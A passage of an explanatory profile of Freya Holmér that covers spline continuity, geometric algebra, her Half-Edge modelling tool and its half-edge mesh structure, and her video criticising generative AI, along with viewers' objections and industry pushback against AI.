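Jule Schmidt and Tino Weinkauf built *Bézier Splines*, an interactive tool for a course at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and credit Holmér's video as their inspiration. They add that a C² spline, which matches accelerations where its curves join, lacks local control but need not be unstable. In Holmér's version, the first curve determines all the later ones, and the effect of moving a point grows by a factor of about 3.7 at each joint. Schmidt and Weinkauf instead set the curvature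 to zero at both ends and solve for all the control points together. Moving a point still changes the whole spline, but the effect shrinks by that factor at each joint.

Older splines behave in the same way. Before computers, designers of ships and cars drew curves with a thin strip of wood or metal held in place by lead weights called ducks, as the University of Washington's *Parametric Curves* explains. The whole strip settles at once, usually into a curve with C² continuity, so it would have been a good counterexample to the runaway spline. Commenters in both MetaFilter discussions noted the absence of these physical splines, and scruss, who had used steel ones in drawing class, found it strange to hear splines described purely in the abstract.

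### Smooth to look at, smooth to move along

A drawn line can look smooth even if a point moving along it would suddenly change speed. If the second curve's second control point is (4, −2) instead of (4, −4), the curve starts in the right direction but at half the speed. G¹, or geometric, continuity requires only that the directions match. That is enough to avoid a corner in a letter, but a camera following the path would jolt.

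G² continuity requires the curvature to match as well. With the second control point at (4, −2), the third can be anywhere on the vertical line x = 3, whereas C² continuity allows only one position. A rounded corner made from a straight line and part of a circle is only G¹, because the curvature jumps from zero to that of the circle. On a shiny surface, this puts a kink in the reflections at the seam.

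Holmér's last chapter compares other kinds of spline, including the Catmull-Rom spline and the B-spline. Both calculate each piece from four neighbouring points. A Catmull-Rom spline passes through all its points except, in the basic version, the two at the ends. Its velocity at each point is half the step between the points on either side. At (0, 4) in the example, those are (0, 0) and (4, 4), so the velocity is (2, 2). The piece runs from (0, 4) to (4, 4) and rises to (2, 4.5) in the middle. A B-spline piece made from the same four points starts at about (0.67, 3.33), goes through (2, 3.83) and touches none of them.

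| Spline | Passes through | Matches at the joints | Moving one point changes | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bézier | The ends of each curve | Whatever the designer sets up | One or two curves | Letters and drawings |
| Catmull-Rom | Its points, apart from the ends | Velocity | Up to four curves | Motion through exact places |
| B-spline | Usually none of its points | Velocity and acceleration | Up to four curves | Gliding cameras, smooth surfaces |
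| KTH's C² spline | All the joints | Velocity and acceleration | The whole spline | Smooth motion through exact places |

An animator who needs a camera to pass through a doorway would choose Catmull-Rom and accept small jumps in acceleration. A B-spline is better for a slow flight over a landscape, where the exact route matters less.

Some curves avoid this trade-off. Ohmnivore, the developer of *com.not-unity.yuksel-splines*, replaced the splines in Unity's own package because none of them match acceleration. The replacements, invented by Cem Yuksel, pass through all their points, match acceleration and have local control. They do this by blending neighbouring curves, so their pieces are not plain cubics like the ones in Holmér's example.

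Viewers with some experience learned a lot from the video. On MetaFilter, a 3D artist finally understood the reasons for rules about curves that had seemed arbitrary, and someone who had fitted C² splines for physics simulations said the pieces now made sense together. Another viewer had expected to know everything in it, but learned that C and G continuity are different. The person who shared the video on an electronics forum, in *What you always wanted to know about splines*, had to take breaks to digest it. Another forum member had used the video to build a tool for the flight paths of enemy ships in a home-made game resembling Galaga.

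### Multiplying vectors

Holmér returned to the dot product in 2023 with *Why Can't You Multiply Vectors?*, a talk for programmers. She first gave it at Handmade Boston, but the organisers lost the footage, so she gave a shorter version at Dutch Game Day. That recording lasts 51 minutes.

Games use several products of vectors, and none of them works like ordinary multiplication. The dot product, for example, turns two vectors into a single number and discards the rest. The talk builds up to geometric algebra, which has a fuller product based on one rule: a vector times itself equals its length squared. Let x and y be steps of length 1 along the two axes, so xx = 1 and yy = 1. The diagonal x + y has a length squared of 2, so

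(x + y)(x + y) = xx + xy + yx + yy = 2 + xy + yx = 2

Therefore yx = −xy, and the order of multiplication matters. In the look-at exercise, the player faced along x and the object lay in the direction 0.8x + 0.6y. Their product is

x(0.8x + 0.6y) = 0.8 + 0.6xy

The 0.8 is the dot product from before. The 0.6 is the sine of the angle, and its sign shows which way the player must turn to face the object. The quantity xy is called a bivector. Its square is −1, so it behaves like the imaginary unit of complex numbers. In three dimensions, the same product leads to quaternions.

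An audience member asked when geometric algebra is useful. Game engines already provide dot products, cross products and quaternions as separate functions, and a programmer can use them without knowing about the geometric product behind them. Geometric algebra mainly helps people who want to know why quaternions follow the rules they do, since they can derive the rules instead of memorising them.

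## A modelling tool and criticism of generative AI, 2024–2026

Quaternions are also part of Holmér's current project, a 3D modelling program for game developers with the working name Half-Edge. Holmér argues that the big modelling programs serve game developers badly because the tools developers need most are underdeveloped and have to be found among panels of buttons they never use. She is following the example of Procreate, a drawing app that does less than the big graphics programs but does it very well.

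Half-Edge is mainly for level art, the walls, floors and props that make up a game's surroundings. It handles meshes of up to about 100,000 polygons and works much like Maya, one of the industry's standard programs. Its grid spacing doubles or halves at each step, so a point on a coarse grid also lies on every finer one and separate pieces of a level fit together. Holmér does not plan to add cameras, simulations or cinema-quality rendering.

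She is most enthusiastic about the UV editor. UV mapping flattens a model's surface, like unfolding a cardboard box, so that a flat picture can cover it. The artist decides how much of the picture each part gets. A wall 2 metres wide that uses 512 pixels of the picture's width has 256 pixels per metre. A 4-metre wall beside it that also uses 512 pixels has only 128 per metre and looks blurrier. Holmér plans for Half-Edge to show this density, let artists unfold models interactively and snap points to a pixel grid.

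The plan also covers normals, which are directions stored at the corners of a mesh. The shader uses them to calculate light. An eight-sided column looks round if neighbouring sides share a normal at each common corner, and faceted if each side has its own. Users will be able to make an edge soft or hard, or have the program set it automatically based on the angle.

### From plugin to standalone program

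Half-Edge began as a Unity plugin. 80 Level's *Check Out This Custom Unity 3D Modeling Tool* describes it as a way for artists to make quick edits without leaving the game scene. The article mentions a standalone version only as a possibility if enough people wanted one. Holmér has since put the plugin on hold to build the standalone program.

She still writes the tool in Unity, an unusual base for a desktop application. To get a title bar that behaved normally, she had to call Windows functions directly. In *a 3D modeling tool for indie game dev (name pending)*, on Handmade Network, a site for programmers who like to build things from scratch, she admitted that using Unity's ready-made interface system was "the opposite vibe of handmade".

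Holmér wrote the editing tools herself. Selection was slow at first because the program tested the points of a mesh one by one to see which lay inside the box the user was drawing. She moved this work to compute shaders, which run general calculations on the graphics processor and can test many points at once. She reported on Handmade Network that selection then ran in real time with more than 16,000 points, fast enough to preview the result while the user was still dragging. Selection can also leave out faces hidden behind others. She later added tabs for working on several models at once and opened the first exported model in 3D-printing software.

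In mid-November 2026 the program was still called Half-Edge and had not been released. According to its Handmade Network page, Holmér plans to sell a commercial indie licence for a one-time payment of about $100 to $150, probably on the game stores Steam or itch.io. She rejects a subscription partly because it would commit her to ongoing technical support, which she can't promise as the only developer. She had learned how much work that could be from years of updating Shader Forge for new versions of Unity.

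### Half-edges and rotations

The working name comes from a way of storing meshes. Cycling '74's *JavaScript and the Half-edge Structure* describes a simple alternative, which is to keep a list of triangles. A square with the corners A, B, C and D, cut along the diagonal from A to C, becomes the triangles ABC and ACD. A program can draw the square from this list, but to find the triangle across the diagonal from ABC, it has to search the list for another triangle that uses both A and C. In a mesh with 100,000 triangles, that could take nearly 100,000 checks for a single edge.

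A half-edge structure stores every edge as two halves that run in opposite directions, one for the face on each side. Going round the two triangles in the same direction gives

ABC: A→B, B→C, C→A

ACD: A→C, C→D, D→A

The diagonal appears in both triangles, as C→A in ABC and A→C in ACD. Each half-edge holds three references, according to the University of Illinois. They typically point to a corner, the next half-edge around the same face, and the other half of the edge, called its twin. To cross the diagonal from ABC, the program goes from C→A to its twin, A→C, then follows C→D and D→A around the neighbouring triangle. This takes the same few steps however large the mesh is.

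The program can also find all the edges that meet at a corner. From A→C it goes to the twin, C→A, and then to the next half-edge, A→B, which is another edge at A. A modelling program looks up such neighbours constantly, for instance to work out which faces must change shape when the user moves a corner.

An edge in this structure has only two halves, so no more than two faces can share it, and the two must agree on which side is the outside. The structure therefore can't represent three walls that meet along a single edge. It can always represent the surface of a solid object, so the University of Illinois considers this limit partly an advantage, because it helps catch errors in a mesh. Holmér wrote both her own structure based on half-edges and the code that turns it into a mesh for the graphics processor to draw.

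She also explained on Handmade Network how the user rotates an object by dragging the mouse, as if rolling a ball. The program divides the distance the mouse has moved by the radius of the control on the screen. This gives the angle in radians, because one radian is the angle whose arc is as long as the radius. With a radius of 100 pixels, dragging 50 pixels to the right turns the object by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The axis of rotation is at right angles to the movement, so here it is vertical on the screen.

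That axis belongs to the camera's view, while the program stores the object's orientation relative to the world. Let w be the orientation when the drag began, c the camera's rotation and d the rotation from the drag, all as quaternions. The new orientation is

c × d × c* × w

where c* is the reverse of c. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the old orientation, switches to the camera's axes, applies the drag and switches back. The order matters, as it did for the vectors in Holmér's talk. While the mouse keeps moving, each new small rotation has to go on the left of d. On the right, it would turn the object around axes that the drag had already tilted.

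### Why the tool has no AI

Half-Edge will have no AI features, and Holmér is writing it without AI. Her plan lists generative AI (systems trained on existing work to produce text, images, sound, video or code) under "Will never happen", next to cryptocurrency. She adds that if such a feature appears, someone has murdered her and is impersonating her.

Holmér writes that she rejects "the obsessive focus on productivity at the cost of human creativity and expression". She is making the program for people who enjoy the craft, and she enjoys the coding and mathematics herself. Some modelling programs let users go back and adjust each operation. Holmér may leave this feature out, partly because it often works badly with direct editing and partly because she wants to emphasise handmade art.

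AI can already do some of this work. In *datasette-agent-modeler 0.1a0* (July 2026), the programmer Simon Willison described how Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, built a plugin at his request that lets an AI agent create and edit 3D models. In his example, the agent puts a cartoon cat in a pot on request. The plugin can't replace a UV editor, but it is a real alternative for someone who only wants a model like this one. It doesn't address Holmér's objection that people lose something when they stop making such things themselves.

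### "Generative AI is a Parasitic Cancer"

Holmér made the argument at length in *Generative AI is a Parasitic Cancer*, a video more than an hour long that was circulating by early January 2025. Her mathematics videos had an audience by then, and some people who discussed this one already knew the spline video well.

The video starts with Holmér looking for information about the GLB file format, as anyone writing a modelling program might. A GLB file packs a 3D model and its textures together. She goes through search results full of pages she identifies as AI-generated, and this takes up roughly the first half hour.

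About 39 minutes in, she turns to deception, complaining that people publish machine-made text as if a person had written it. *Weird AI Blog Spam That Eats Godot Forum Posts*, a developer's post on the forum of Godot, another game engine, gives a good example. The developer describes searching for documentation and finding, at the top of the results, an article whose title promised a solution "After 6 Months of Testing". It turned out to be an AI rewrite of a post from the same forum. The solution may have been sound, since a person had worked it out, but the six months of testing, which gave readers a reason to trust the article, were apparently invented.

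Holmér then mourns what people lose when machines take over expression, and what the industry takes from artists. Spujb, a viewer who defended the video on the discussion site Lemmy, says that at around 43 minutes she also treats the technology as a human triumph. According to spujb, she objects that generative AI quickly lost its connection with helping people express themselves. Spujb makes exceptions, such as for artists who use AI as an extension of themselves, and blames the companies that developed it for profit and trained it on art without consent.

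Holmér does not explain the title until 1 hour and 5 minutes in. In a Lemmy thread, a critic called FaceDeer asked an AI for her reasons and posted its summary, so the wording may not be hers. According to the summary, she calls generative AI parasitic because it needs human communication and creativity as training data but also erodes them. She calls it a cancer because it spreads quickly, replaces human work and will be hard to treat, with measures against it potentially causing harm just as chemotherapy can damage healthy cells.

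The Godot article is parasitic in this sense, since it depended on a forum post and then outranked it. The summary also compares generative AI to a parasite that gives its host nothing in return, which is harder to defend because FaceDeer used it in that thread to get a short answer about a long video. The comparison with cancer is more careful than it sounds, because it allows for the drawbacks of a cure.

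404 Media's *Study Finds A Third of New Websites are AI-Generated* supports the claim that AI text is spreading. It also reports that researchers found the web becoming "aggressively positive" as this text increased. A third is a large share for a technology that most people had barely heard of before late 2022, but the figure covers new websites rather than the pages people actually see. People may see few or many of these sites, depending on how good their search engine is.

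### Objections from viewers

A commenter in Sheldan's thread, kitnaht, said that Holmér was completely wrong about which pages were AI-generated, but gave no examples. The objection could in principle be right, since people were filling websites with padded articles to attract searches long before chatbots, and a person can write as blandly as a machine. A few mistakes would weaken Holmér's demonstration but hardly affect her point about deception, because the lack of a label matters more if a careful reader can't tell whether a person wrote a page.

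Others blamed the search. One viewer who searched for "glb file format" scrolled past seven AI-generated links to reach the official specification. Another searched for the specification by name and got it as the first result. A third, using the paid search engine Kagi, found almost nothing but AI text with the short query, but got good results when asking how to read data from a GLB file.

So a more precise search does help. The first viewer replied that the official document was not the point, because they missed how a search used to lead to many different people writing about a subject and related topics. The advice helps beginners least, because they often don't know the right words yet. Someone who has just downloaded a GLB file may only want to know what it is, and may not know to ask for a specification as a programmer would.

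Another objection was that people, rather than their tools, are responsible for bad work. The viewer who raised it, partly for the sake of argument, thought that someone with a trained eye could make good pictures with an image generator, and that Hollywood had made plenty of rubbish without one. The viewer blamed people who use AI in a medium they can't judge, but conceded that AI had made bad work so easy to produce that there was now an explosion of it. In doing so, the viewer accepted much of Holmér's case about the web, since her search results depend on the quantity of such pages, whoever is to blame for them. More hopefully, the viewer predicted that people would get bored and value good work more, whether or not it involved AI.

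Sheldan answered criticism of the video's title by pointing to Holmér's explanation in the video, but FaceDeer replied that nobody who disagreed with the title would watch for an hour to reach it. This is probably the most practical objection, because viewers decide whether to click long before they hear her explanation, which anticipates criticism of the wording, or her praise for the technology, which might have won over some sceptics.

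### Trust and cultural pushback

Holmér returned to the subject in May 2025 in an interview on the Wookash Podcast, *On math, shaders and burnout with Freya Holmér!*. Much of the interview was about staying motivated, juggling several projects and getting enough sleep. According to daily.dev's *On math, shaders and burnout with Freya Holmér*, she also suggested that AI behind anonymous accounts could threaten trust on social media, and she called for cultural pushback against AI in creative industries.

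This extends the argument about search results to people. A reader can check an article about a file format against the specification, but has no comparable document for checking a stranger's account of their own life.

The games industry already has some of the pushback Holmér wants. Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) quotes the developer of the hit game Arc Raiders, who called the backlash "sensational". Josh Griffiths, in *Video Game Developers That Have Spoken Out Against AI*, lists studios and publishers that refuse to use it. The publisher Hooded Horse uses its contracts to ban AI-generated assets, and advises developers not to use them even as placeholders, in case one slips into the finished game. Eric Barone, who made Stardew Valley, gives a reason much like Holmér's. He makes games to express himself, so letting an AI do it would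 defeat the purpose.

Griffiths had hoped to find more names, and notes that even Lucas Pope, a celebrated independent developer, has considered using generative AI in his next game. Griffiths also thinks it is already impossible to tell whether a game's code came from AI, and expects AI art to become harder to recognise. Players therefore have to take developers at their word. The same is true of Half-Edge, although Holmér's years of public notes about its mathematics make her easier to believe.

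As AI improves and bad pages show fewer obvious signs, the part of Holmér's criticism that relies on spotting them will get weaker, but her worries about deception and trust will get stronger. These worries concern what generative AI does to creative work and to communication between people. daily.dev's summary of the interview and these viewers' accounts of the video don't mention the separate question of whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems, but they are too limited to show what Holmér thinks about it.
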